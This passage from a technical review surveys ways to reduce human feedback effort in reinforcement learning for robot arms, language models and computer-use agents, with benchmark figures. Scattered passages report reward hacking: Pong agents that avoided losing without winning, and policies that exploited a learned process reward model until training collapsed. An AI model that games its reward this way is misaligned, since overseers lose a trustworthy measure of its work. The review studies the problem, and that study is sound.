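A two-second clip of an arm with seven action dimensions, at ten commands a second, contains 140 action values. For a robot with 56 dimensions, it contains 1,120. If a person prefers that clip, any of those values might be the reason. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the total reward for each clip, so the reward model can credit the wrong step and still predict the person's choice correctly. Separating the possibilities requires other comparisons in which the same step appears alongside different ones.

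Shorter clips narrow the choice, but each comparison is less useful. Christiano and colleagues would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results with single frames. Longer clips helped more than shorter ones, though less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so cutting clips further saved little time. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which the time per answer was roughly proportional to the length of the clip.

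Some parts of an action aren't visible in a video clip. The standard rewards for the simulated robots include a penalty for large motor torques, which Christiano and colleagues removed because people can't see torques. A robot with many joints can often make the same visible movement with different forces, and comparing clips doesn't train it to use the smaller ones.

### The agent still has to search

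An agent with a reward model still has to find behaviour that the model scores highly. When Wang and colleagues apply their interface to a table of states and actions, the amount of practice the agent needs grows in proportion to the number of actions, as it does with a known reward.

In simulation, the agent's practice requires only computing time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that each Atari game took about $25 of computing and $36 of human feedback, priced at the US minimum wage. With a real robot, someone usually also has to supervise the practice and reset the robot, so comparisons can reduce the time people spend giving feedback but barely reduce the time they spend beside the robot.

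People can make the search easier by preferring partial progress. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game's score. People tended to prefer clips in which the agent came closer to overtaking, and the agent trained on their preferences did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the score.

Directed exploration also helps. In UBP2, the agent learns to predict how the environment will respond, and plans movements with either a high predicted reward or an uncertain outcome. Nabail and colleagues tested it on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. A program with access to the true reward answered all the comparisons. Averaged over training, UBP2 succeeded in 76.1% of attempts. A simpler version, which had no bonus for uncertainty and chose its comparisons less carefully, averaged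 62.6%. On a task where the arm sweeps an object into a hole, UBP2 averaged 36.4% and the simpler version 1.1%, with the same number of comparisons.

Closing a door had a budget of 500 comparisons and hammering a nail had 10,000. The arm's action is the same four numbers in every task, so the action space can't explain the difference. Even with 10,000 comparisons, UBP2 averaged only 29.9% on the hammer task. Nabail and colleagues took these budgets from common practice, so the budgets aren't measurements of the fewest comparisons that would work.

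### Clips that look alike

At the start of training, the robot mostly moves aimlessly, and a person has little reason to prefer one clip to another. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of pair that are hard to label, those with clips in which the robot hardly moves and those in which both clips show nearly the same movement. A system that picks the pairs whose predicted preferences are least certain may choose these.

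SENIOR first keeps the 30% of pairs with the most movement, then picks those in which the two main directions of movement differ most. It also rewards the agent for visiting places that are common in the clips already compared but that it has rarely visited itself. On six Meta-World tasks, its stronger version averaged 97% success, compared with 53% to 70% for five earlier methods. On the door-lock task, it came close to 100% with 250 comparisons, while the others needed at least 1,000.

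A program again supplied the comparisons. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of them wrong, performance dropped sharply on the two tasks they tested. They also tested simulation-trained policies on a real robot arm. These policies succeeded in 60% to 100% of trials on four tasks, but no person had supplied the comparisons for them either.

Clips can also become similar later, when the agent has settled on one way of behaving. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) shows this in a simulated maze. After 20 comparisons, an agent trained with an earlier method was still exploring the wrong corner. All its clips came from there, so comparing them gave no information about the route to the goal.

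PB² trains three agents on the same reward model. One maximises the predicted reward. The other two also earn a bonus for behaving recognisably differently, as long as they do at least 90% as well as the first. In the maze, one of them found the better route, and the next comparisons taught the reward model to prefer it. Over five runs, PB² scored 146 on average after 20 comparisons, while the earlier method scored 111. After eight comparisons, PB² had been behind, scoring 19 to the earlier method's 31.

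Driss and colleagues also made their simulated teacher answer at random whenever the returns of the two clips were within 10% of each other. With this teacher, PB² reached a return of about 750 on a task where a two-legged robot learns to walk, while two earlier methods reached about 400 and 350. With a teacher that never made mistakes, PB² did only about as well as the better of those two, so its advantage came mostly from showing the teacher pairs that were easier to tell apart.

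The table shows how long people would have taken to make these comparisons at three to five seconds each, the speed Christiano and colleagues measured. The scores are not comparable between rows.

| Method and tasks | Comparisons per task | Estimated human time | Result | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENIOR, six arm tasks | 250 or 1,000 | 13 to 83 minutes | 97% final success | 53–70% |
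| PB², two-legged walking with random answers to near-ties | 100 | 5 to 8 minutes | return of about 750 | about 350 and 400 |
| UBP2, ten arm tasks | 500 to 10,000 | 25 minutes to 14 hours | 76.1% success, averaged over training | 60.8–62.6% |

Driss and colleagues did not test on Meta-World because it often takes 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons, which they consider unrealistic for people. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors in 2017, 3,000 comparisons take two and a half to four hours. Those contractors spent longer than that on a single Atari game, but it is a long time to spend teaching a robot arm to open a drawer.

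### Where nobody has compared anything

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips people have compared. Its predictions for other behaviour can be too high, and the agent is likely to find behaviour where they are because it searches for high predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

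They therefore recommend collecting comparisons throughout training, though less and less often. Each new batch shows people what the agent has recently learned to do, including any behaviour that the reward model overrates. So people can't make all the comparisons before the agent starts to learn, and the same is true of corrections.

A common way to find the gaps is to train several reward models on the same answers and look for clips on which their predictions differ. Christiano and colleagues used three models and chose the pairs of clips on which the predictions differed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Driss and colleagues found a possible reason in their navigation task, where the separate models were very similar and the agents trained on them behaved much alike. The models' predictions can therefore match even for a behaviour on which none of the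 models has enough data to be reliable.

Making the agent avoid uncertain behaviour doesn't reliably help either. When Nabail and colleagues reversed UBP2's bonus after training so that the planner avoided uncertainty, success on a coffee-machine button task fell from 86.2% to 51.0%.

### Easy to judge, hard to demonstrate

Comparisons have the clearest advantage over corrections when a person can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it. Less than an hour of comparing clips was enough to teach the robot to do backflips, though nobody could have steered it through one by hand. A person would have had to set the right torques many times a second on a body unlike their own. The number of action dimensions was not the difficulty, since the robot has only three motors.

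In the plug task, by contrast, correcting the robot is easier than comparing clips. An operator with a SpaceMouse can free the plug in a few seconds and show the right movement in all six dimensions. In a video clip, a plug that is one millimetre off may look the same as one that is about to go in. Comparisons also come after the arm has moved, so they can't stop it from breaking the socket. They suit tasks in which the agent can fail often without doing much harm, as in simulation.

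For robots with dozens of action dimensions, the case for comparisons is still mostly theoretical. The largest action space in these experiments has 12 dimensions and belongs to PB²'s four-legged robot. That robot had a budget of 1,000 comparisons, while the two-legged walker, with six action dimensions, had 100 for walking and 250 for running. The difference in action space may not fully explain the four-legged robot's larger budget, because that robot also has a much larger state space and the walker's budget varied between tasks with the same action space.

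Demonstrations and comparisons can also be combined. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes a 2018 extension in which the agent first learns from human demonstrations. Each demonstration is then ranked above anything the agent has done, which gives the reward model comparisons that no person has to make. This requires someone who can demonstrate the task at least roughly, so it would help with the plug but not with the backflip.

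## Do very large sets of discrete actions, such as text, cause the same trouble?

A language model picks each token from a list thousands of times longer than an Atari agent's. By default the list is the model's whole vocabulary, which has 128,000 tokens in the case of Llama-3, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). With a round figure of 100,000, the number of possible 20-token answers is

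$$(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$$

Picking one short reply takes about 332 bits, nearly as many as the 372 bits for one action of a 56-dimensional robot. At one bit per comparison, a person would need more than 300 perfect comparisons to specify the reply.

People need far less feedback than that to change how a language model answers. Correcting language models still takes a lot of effort, mainly because someone has to read long outputs and find where they went wrong.

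### Why the count matters so little

Before anyone gives feedback, a language model has learned to predict the next token from text. This pretraining makes nearly all of the $10^{100}$ sequences so improbable that the model will never produce them. If only two tokens are plausible at each of the 20 positions, about a million answers remain, and picking one takes 20 bits. Many of those answers differ only in wording, so nobody needs to choose between them.

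The same argument works if we treat a whole answer as a single action, which turns the task into a bandit problem with $10^{100}$ options. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, prove how much data is enough for several ways of learning in this setting, and the number of possible texts appears in none of their bounds. The bound for a learner that first estimates the cost of each answer contains the factor

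$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\pi^*$ is the ideal one and $y$ is an answer. Suppose the ideal model always gives one particular answer, and the starting model gives it with probability $p$. Then $C$ is $1/p$. For a model that picks tokens at random, that is $10^{100}$. For a pretrained model that already gives the right answer once in a hundred attempts, it is 100.

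The number of possible answers can therefore still cause trouble when people want something the model almost never produces. A robot policy that starts from scratch has this problem on most tasks. One that has copied some demonstrations has a head start, though a smaller one than a language model has.

An experiment in *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect support. The method responds to a correction by changing the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each position. A model needed an average of 20.2 sessions to learn a simulated user's preferences when the method adjusted two tokens per position, 10.3 with four, and 9.8 with 20. Nearly all the useful changes were among a few tokens to which the model already gave high probability.

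### Rewriting an answer

Rewriting text is the closest equivalent to an absolute correction. An editor can change three words and leave the rest alone, whereas an operator who corrects one finger of a robot hand has to keep the other fingers in place.

Misra and colleagues point out that an edit contains three kinds of feedback. The edited text is an example to copy, it is presumably better than the original, and the number of changes measures how bad the original was. They tested the first two on summaries and emails, with a language model playing the user. A thorough user fixed everything that didn't match a hidden list of preferences, while a partial user fixed only some of it. For each kind of user, they trained on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails.

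The table shows how much editing the new answers still needed from a thorough user, as a fraction of their length. Lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring the edited text to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
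| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training a model to copy edited summaries worked well when the edits were thorough, but training it on comparisons between the original and edited versions made its summaries worse than no training. When the edits were partial, copying hardly worked, because a partly fixed summary is a poor example. Comparisons helped more in that case, because the partly fixed summary was still better than the original. No method was best in every case. Robot methods involve the same choice between treating a correction as the right action and treating it only as a better one.

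These results don't show how long a person would take to make the edits. Misra and colleagues argue that the edits are little extra work because users make them anyway to get a text they can use. That holds for emails, but a user who doesn't know whether a legal argument is right can't fix it.

### Comparing answers

Comparing two answers takes less skill than rewriting one, and the reward model can use the same Bradley-Terry formula as for robot clips. But reading two 500-word answers at 250 words a minute takes four minutes, about 60 times as long as the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed per pair of clips. As with clips, a reader's choice doesn't show the reason for it, which may be a wrong date, a rude opening or the overall length.

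### Marking every step

People can show where a piece of reasoning goes wrong by marking each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known dataset of this kind, OpenAI's PRM800K. It contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 maths problems. The labels train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct.

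Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral meant the step was correct but made no progress. They saw the right final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one way of solving the problem. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, people judged several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all the alternatives were wrong. The model then continued from an acceptable step. This resembles taking over from a robot and then handing back control, and it had a similar drawback. Some solutions kept adding reasonable remarks without making much progress, and others went wrong so often that someone had to supervise them constantly.

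In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers checked each one only up to its first mistake. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current reward model rated highly, so labellers spent their time on mistakes the reward model had missed.

A solution in the PRM800K dataset has about 11 labelled steps. If the first mistake is equally likely to be at any of 11 steps or nowhere, identifying which gives 3.6 bits of information, compared with one bit for a right/wrong verdict. But the dataset had 1,085,590 labels before filtering, which would take about 3,000 hours at ten seconds each.

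The labels did help. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the process reward model picked a correct solution from 100 attempts 72.9% of the time. The figure was 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers, although it had learned from far more solutions, and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

### Replacing the people who label steps

Since then, researchers have replaced much of this human labelling with automatic feedback from repeated attempts to finish a solution, judgements by other AI models, and checks that a program can run.

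Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared human labels with two kinds of labels made by models. For the first kind, they had a model finish the solution eight times from a given step, and marked the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. This can mark a bad step as correct, because a good model may recover from it. For the second kind, they asked a larger language model to judge each step.

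They tested how well the resulting reward models found the first error in a solution, using an F1 score that combines success on flawed and correct solutions. The model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5, the one trained on AI judgements 46.5 and the one trained on repeated attempts 40.1. The model trained on human labels scored highest despite having fewer training samples, 264,000 against 860,000 for each automatic method. The solutions also differed, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole gap.

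When the reward models had to pick the best of eight answers, the order reversed. Repeated attempts gave 65.9% correct answers, AI judgements 65.3% and human labels 64.9%. None of them beat taking the most common answer, which was correct 66.2% of the time. The clear advantage of human step labels in locating mistakes therefore didn't carry over to choosing answers.

By 2026, some methods needed no labels. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) insert a "+" after each step of a solution before a possible first error, and a "−" after the error. They measure the probability a language model assigns to these marks. Judging several solutions together makes the estimates more reliable, and a reward model learns to find the error positions that score best.

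This unsupervised reward model reached 60.1% when picking the best of eight answers, and an otherwise identical one trained on PRM800K's human labels reached 60.0%. The unsupervised model may still be worse than the best supervised models at locating errors, but it was harder to exploit as a training reward. One policy learned to get high scores from the human-labelled model within 50 training iterations, and training collapsed, while the same policy trained to the end with the unsupervised model. A different policy eventually exploited both.

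### Answers that a program can check

Nobody has to judge the individual steps if the reward comes from a result that a computer can check, such as whether a maths answer matches the known one or a program passes a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason largely from such rewards, and attributes its success to hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power rather than large-scale human annotation. People still have to supply the questions and the checker, but one checker can score millions of attempts.

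Like the robot's reward for inserting the plug, this reward doesn't help a model that never succeeds. It also gives full marks to a right answer reached through bad reasoning. Newer work therefore extends automatic checks to single steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check that each step has the right type of input and output, which needs no step labels. This check can reject a step that returns a word instead of a number, but it can miss a number that makes no sense. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses formal logic to build wrong solutions whose first mistake is known in advance, and notes that finding the first error remains difficult.

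*DeepSeek-R1* still relied on people to write training examples for tasks whose answers could not be checked reliably. It limited reinforcement learning with a learned reward to a few hundred steps, because the longer a policy trains on such a reward, the better it gets at exploiting it.

People also have to check the AI judges. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labelled the steps taken by another model that searches for documents before answering a question. The research team checked 50 runs by hand and agreed with 84% of the labels. In a separate audit by a stronger AI model, agreement varied by the kind of step. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the score was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. Whether a reasoning step adds "new useful information" is partly a matter of opinion. Reasoning steps made up only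 10% of the audit, so a high overall score can hide poor agreement on them, even though they are the steps for which no other check exists.

### Clicking and typing

Computer-use agents look at a screen and then click, scroll or type. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million places to click. A button covers hundreds of pixels, though, so most clicks do the same thing as those next to them, and the agent is usually choosing between a few dozen buttons, links and fields. A small error in a click usually makes no difference, although a click just past the edge of "Save" may land on "Delete". This tolerance for small errors makes clicks more like a robot's movements than words are.

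*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) records how people correct a web agent. Twenty people each did 20 tasks on real websites, such as finding a flight within a budget. They could pause the agent, take over and hand back control at any time. On the ten tasks that everyone did, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person took 1.6, and the person was active for 24 of the 117 seconds. On tasks that people chose themselves, they took an average of 0.9 of the 7.0 steps. The paper also reports a total of 1,476 human steps, about three times what these averages imply, so the share of human work is uncertain.

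People stepped in when the agent picked the wrong item or got stuck in a loop, as they do with robot arms. They also stepped in because they had left something out of their instructions. Some realized they wanted a particular brand of toothpaste only when the agent was about to buy a different one. An automatic check can't catch this kind of mistake, since the agent has done what the instruction asked.

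Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict when a user would take over from an agent. The best model had an F1 score of 0.30 for steps where people intervened, close to the 0.27 calculated from *Q-OIL*'s results for robot arms. In a test with 16 participants, using these predictions to decide when to ask the user raised people's ratings of the agent by 36.8%. The agent itself didn't learn from the corrections.

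*OpenClaw-RL* does train the agent, using each reply from the user as feedback on the agent's previous action. If the user writes that the agent should have checked a file first, a judge model gives the action a low score and turns the message into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how probable each token of the old response would now be. Tokens that become less probable were presumably part of the problem, so a single sentence from the user produces feedback on every token.

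The system learned a user's preferences after 10.3 sessions on average when it used scores and hints together. It needed 14.1 sessions with scores alone. With hints alone it needed 29.7, because many replies contain no usable hint. Language models simulated the users, and the preferences were simple, such as avoiding bold text or writing at least 100 tokens of comments. Wang and colleagues also trained an agent to operate a graphical interface, but with feedback from an AI judge instead of a user. Its success rate was 33%, compared with 31% when it learned only from whether the task was complete.

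*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses follow-up messages from real conversations in a related way. These messages often have nothing to do with the previous answer, and the method then barely changes the model. The conversations are all chats, so they don't test corrections to clicks.

### Feedback on every click from another model

*ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-use agent advice after every action without involving a person. An analyser model compares the screen before and after a click, scores the step and writes what the agent should have done. The analyser learned to do this from examples labelled by a larger model, Kimi K3.

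As in *OpenClaw-RL*, the system recalculates the probability of each token with the advice added. For a token $y$ in a situation $h$ with advice $g$, the change is

$$\delta = \log \pi(y \mid h, g) - \log \pi(y \mid h)$$

These changes were unreliable on their own. More than 80% of the tokens in correct steps became less probable, so training directly on the changes would have discouraged good actions. The system therefore multiplies $\delta$ by the step's score $s$ and passes the result through a gate, $\sigma(5 s \delta)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the advice halves a token's probability, so that $\delta$ is −0.69. The gate is then 0.03 if the step was good ($s = 1$), so the change has almost no effect, and 0.97 if the step was bad ($s = -1$).

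The table shows success rates on OSWorld-Verified, a set of everyday computer tasks, for two small models with 8 billion parameters each. Neither model trained on the held-out tasks, which involve the Chrome browser or several applications at once.

| Model and tasks | Before training | Reward for finished tasks only | *ComputerSD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, all tasks | 33.8% | 37.9% | 39.8% |
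| General model, held-out tasks | 23.0% | 21.6% | 27.5% |
| Computer-use model, all tasks | 41.3% | 43.8% | 47.9% |
| Computer-use model, held-out tasks | 31.6% | 30.2% | 35.4% |

The step-by-step feedback helped most on the held-out tasks, where training on finished tasks alone made both models slightly worse. On the kinds of task used in training, the general model did no better with the feedback (47.5%) than without it (48.2%).

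A person could hardly have given this much feedback. Each training run had 180 updates with 32 attempts each, and an attempt could last 30 steps, for a total of up to 172,800 steps. At ten seconds a step, a person would need up to 480 hours to review them all. Having few sensible clicks on each screen doesn't shorten the review, because the time depends on how many steps the agent practises.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

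As with the jammed plug, a language agent's mistake may show only much later. An agent that misreads a file, for example, may write a hundred lines of code before a test fails. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that DAgger, which needs a correction at every step, suits robots better than language agents, because many of a language agent's actions can't be judged until a tool returns a result or the task ends. Its method looks for the first error in a run and has the agent practise from there.

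*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) nevertheless reports good results with a version of DAgger for coding agents. A teacher model takes some of the turns during the agent's own runs, so the agent learns to recover from its own mistakes. For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, this worked better than either copying finished examples or learning only from outcomes. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the objection is strongest when the teacher must judge a step without knowing its consequences, and a teacher that keeps working on the task can see some of them. A human teacher would be much more expensive, because an expert would have to read the code and the earlier steps before taking each turn.

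In *ToolComp* (2025), for example, annotators worked through tasks in which a model calls tools such as a search engine. They marked the model's thought, tool choice and tool input as right or wrong, and rewrote any wrong step before the model continued. This produced a valid chain of steps for each task, but someone had to follow the whole task.

Text is also easier than a robot's movements because the model can reproduce a corrected token exactly, so the small leftover errors behind Simchowitz and colleagues' result for continuous actions don't arise. But one wrong token can still lead the model into an unfamiliar situation. Exact matching can also be too strict, because most tasks have several good solutions. Du and colleagues found that advice written before an attempt discouraged correct steps when the agent solved the task differently.

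A person correcting text can also stop, reread it and look something up, whereas a robot's operator may have less than a second before the plug jams or a tool falls. Computer-use agents fall between the two. A person can take their time reviewing a draft email, but once the agent has sent it or paid for the wrong flight, an edit no longer helps. Such actions need someone to approve them beforehand or be watching when they happen.

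## Which methods reduce the human work, and what do they give up?

Several methods greatly reduce the time people spend steering a robot, in one case to less than 1% of training steps. Some have the agent ask for help less often or learn more from each human takeover. Others use a model to do part of the person's job, or have a few people supervise many robots. These methods usually create other work, such as recording data beforehand, preparing recovery routines or labelling results. Most still need someone available in case the robot gets into trouble.

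### Letting the agent decide when to ask

A person who decides when to step in has to watch the agent all the time. If the agent decides instead, the person can do something else until it requests help, but this works only if it does so at the right moments.

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) presents SPARQ, a method in which the agent asks for help when its results have become clearly worse or haven't improved for a set number of steps. The helper's action then replaces the agent's own. Each request uses part of a fixed budget, and the agent must wait before asking again.

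SPARQ was tested on a simulated arm that learned to pick up a cube, with only two action dimensions. An agent that asked for help at every step used 26.6% of the budget, while SPARQ used 13.2%. Both succeeded every time by the end of training, compared with 61% of the time for an agent that never asked. But an agent that asked at random also succeeded every time, and it used slightly less of the budget than SPARQ, 12.6%. The experiment therefore shows that the agent didn't need help at every step, but not that stalled progress is a good sign of when it needs help.

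Muraleedharan and J H say the random agent succeeded because the task was simple. Asking at every step took only 1.33 requests per success, so most episodes must have ended within a step or two, and the timing of a request hardly mattered.

On a real robot, a rule based on progress may not trigger a request when the robot needs help. An arm can make steady progress towards a socket while holding the plug at an angle that will bend its pins. SPARQ also makes no requests during the waiting period or after the budget has run out, however dangerous the situation.

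Another common rule is to ask for help when the agent is uncertain. EnsembleDAgger, for example, trains several networks and calls a person when their proposed actions differ too much. This can fail. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, give an example from a driving simulator in which the car was pointing in a dangerous direction, but the uncertainty was too low to trigger a call. After a few visits to a dangerous place, the networks may agree on what to do there and still be wrong. A second rule, which imitated people's past decisions to intervene, called for help when the car was safe, probably because the people had been too cautious.

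In AGSA, a separate gate calls a person to take over from the driving agent. The person says whether the call was justified, drives for a few steps, and then says whether this takeover went better than the previous one. From these answers, the gate learns the long-term value of calling a person in each state, $Q_g(s, 1)$, and of letting the agent continue, $Q_g(s, 0)$. It calls when the first is higher. As in *RLIF*, the driving agent learns from a negative reward for the action just before each handover, not by copying the person.

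College students then supervised training in the simulator for 20,000 steps per method, with random delays to imitate remote operation. The second column includes steps when a person was only watching. A dangerous event is a collision or leaving the road.

| Method | Steps involving a person | Dangerous events in training | Success in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP, person decides | 100% | 64 | 17% |
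| RLIF, person decides | 100% | 63 | 19% |
| EnsembleDAgger, uncertainty decides | 86.5% | 55 | 0% |
| Imitating past interventions | 47% | 66 | 0% |
| AGSA, learned gate decides | 39.5% | 51 | 40% |

EnsembleDAgger involved people in most of the steps, yet its agent never completed a test drive. The gate may not be the only reason, because the method also copies people's driving. A test with a simulated walking robot isolates the gate's effect better. In that test, which used trained policies in place of people, Xue and colleagues replaced only AGSA's gate with one based on uncertainty, and the average normalised score fell from 118 to 18.

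The students also found AGSA less tiring. On a five-point scale, they rated the concentration it required at 1.6 and their anxiety at 2.0, compared with 4.7 and 4.3 for RLIF. Driving takes only two action dimensions, though, and Xue and colleagues note that this makes it relatively easy for people to help.

In AGSA, people judge only the calls that the gate makes. The student can mark a call as unnecessary if the car was safe, but nobody records a missed call if the gate doesn't call and the car leaves the road. The gate can still learn something from its model of which driving people prefer, but that model comes from comparisons of the students' own driving.

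### Training a model to give the feedback

The Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained in 2017 took over a person's yes/no decisions. *GUIDE* similarly replaces a person's ratings. Fifty people rated agents continuously by moving a mouse for ten minutes per training run, and the system added each rating to the task's own reward. Meanwhile, a network learned to predict the person's rating for any state and action. The network then replaced the person for another ten minutes of training.

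In two maze games, where the agent had to find a treasure or catch an opponent, the success rate was up to 30% higher than with the same algorithm without ratings. In a simpler bowling game, the ratings made little difference. It is unclear how much the stand-in contributed to these results, because *GUIDE* checks it by plotting its predictions for new attempts and doesn't compare the second ten minutes with and without it.

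The agents' actions also had only two or three dimensions. In the mazes, the agent chose a destination and a conventional planner took it there. To rate the movements of a robot hand, the network would have to learn how people judge many more combinations of actions, and ten minutes of ratings might not be enough.

When the network standing in for the human is wrong, there may be nobody watching to notice. The agent may then move towards behaviour that nobody has rated and that the network overrates, as can happen with a reward model trained on comparisons.

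In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a person corrects a few of the agent's actions. In states without a correction, the system treats the action that the agent's own network currently values most as the right one. This requires fewer human labels and keeps the policy close to what it has already learned, but the network may also reinforce its own mistakes until the reward or a new correction outweighs them. The method also needs a finite list of actions, so it wouldn't work on a robot arm with continuous actions unless it were changed.

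### Letting the robot recover by itself

Predicting ratings doesn't correct a failure such as a jammed plug, so other systems also automate the operator's takeover. UniIntervene, from Deng and colleagues, has a part for each of the operator's three tasks: judging how the attempt is going, deciding when to step in, and bringing the robot back to a good position.

The first part learns from recordings of earlier attempts to estimate how close the current attempt is to success, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a successful attempt, the target value rises evenly from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last. For a failed attempt, it stays at 0 throughout. During practice, a network predicts what the cameras will show after the next action and estimates the value of the predicted situation.

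The second part looks for stalled progress. A low value alone isn't a good reason to step in, since the value can drop briefly while the robot adjusts its grip. The system therefore defines a risk based on the last eight steps:

$$R_t = (1 - V_t) \sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^{\,i} \, (0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i})$$

$V_t$ is the current value and $\Delta V$ is its change at each step. The expected progress is 0.005 per step, so a whole task would take 200 steps. If the plug is stuck and the value has stayed at 0.5 for eight steps, the risk is about 0.014. If the value had been rising by 0.01 per step, the risk would be −0.014. A network learns to predict the risk, and recovery starts when the prediction is zero or higher.

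The third part chooses where the arm should go. For each task, the system stores 120 to 240 past situations, each paired with a better state that the robot reached soon afterwards. It finds the stored situation most like the current one, and a second policy moves the arm towards the paired state. For a jammed plug, the better state could be a position just above the socket. In a test on two tasks, removing this choice of target lowered success from 95% to 85%, although the trigger remained just as accurate.

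Across five tasks, UniIntervene reduced the average intervention rate from HIL-SERL's 34.3% to 14.6%. At those rates, a person would steer for about 9 minutes of each hour of robot motion instead of 21. Average success rose from 81% to 88%. With 20 test episodes per task, that is seven more successes in 100 episodes, which could be due to chance.

Much of the human work moved earlier, because the value estimate and the memory need recordings of past successes, failures and interventions. A wrong value estimate may cause the system to interrupt a good attempt or let a bad one continue. If the memory contains nothing like the current failure, the arm may move toward an unsuitable state. Deng and colleagues therefore keep a person available for rare or unsafe failures.

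### One demonstration and a few rules

AutoSERL, the system in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaces live corrections with fixed rules and a single recorded demonstration. If the arm is more than 2 cm from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, a controller moves it towards a point further along. If the arm makes no progress near the target object for 20 steps, the controller moves it back to a safe position and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten of these interventions, the system switches them off so the policy can improve on the demonstration. In one case, the trained policy inserted a plug in 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration.

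AutoSERL and HIL-SERL both learned six tasks well enough to succeed in all 50 test episodes. Across the six tasks, AutoSERL needed 154 minutes of training and HIL-SERL needed 237, although HIL-SERL started with 20 demonstrations. AutoSERL was faster on the three hanging tasks, equally fast on two others, and slightly slower on USB insertion (8 minutes versus 6). Starting positions didn't vary in this comparison. AutoSERL still needed people to record its demonstration, choose two recovery points on it, and label the rewards by hand.

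The rules can also make learning worse. On the insertion tasks, the researchers kept the rule that pulls the arm towards the path but removed the recovery rule. The robot then learned less well than with no automatic help, because the remaining rule sometimes guided it into positions where it nearly got stuck.

AutoSERL needed more human help when *UniIntervene++* tested it on a different set of tasks, which included folding a towel. People controlled the robot for 14.3% of the training steps on average, and for 33.6% on the towel task. In a task where the robot had to move a ring, the gripper once closed without catching it. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path but didn't reopen the gripper, so the robot carried on without the ring.

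The system in *UniIntervene++* can handle this case because it includes CodePolicy, a program for the task that can reopen the gripper and try again. While the robot practises, a separate network learns when to use CodePolicy, when to steer the robot back towards a demonstration, and when to let the policy act. The network receives a small penalty for using either kind of help. Regular periods without help show how much the policy can do by itself.

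The table compares all four systems on the same five tasks, with 60 test episodes per task.

| System | Average success | Training steps under human control | Main source of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% | A person |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% | Rules based on one demonstration |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% | A recovery policy trained beforehand |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.77% | CodePolicy and demonstrated paths |

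With UniIntervene++, a person would steer for about 28 seconds per hour of robot motion. Some kind of intervention still took place during 56% of the training steps, but nearly all of it was automated. On the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it improved.

The trained policies succeeded about 50% of the time without steering towards the demonstrations, but without CodePolicy they never succeeded on either of the two tasks in that test. Most of the person's work has therefore moved into preparing a program that suits the task, and *UniIntervene++* doesn't report how long that takes.

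The program relies on estimates of where objects are, so it can complete all its movements and still fail the task. The network that chooses between controllers can learn from such failures to use the program less, which UniIntervene can't do because its recovery system stays fixed during practice. But learning this takes more attempts, and a person still has to prevent damage during them.

### Learning more from each takeover

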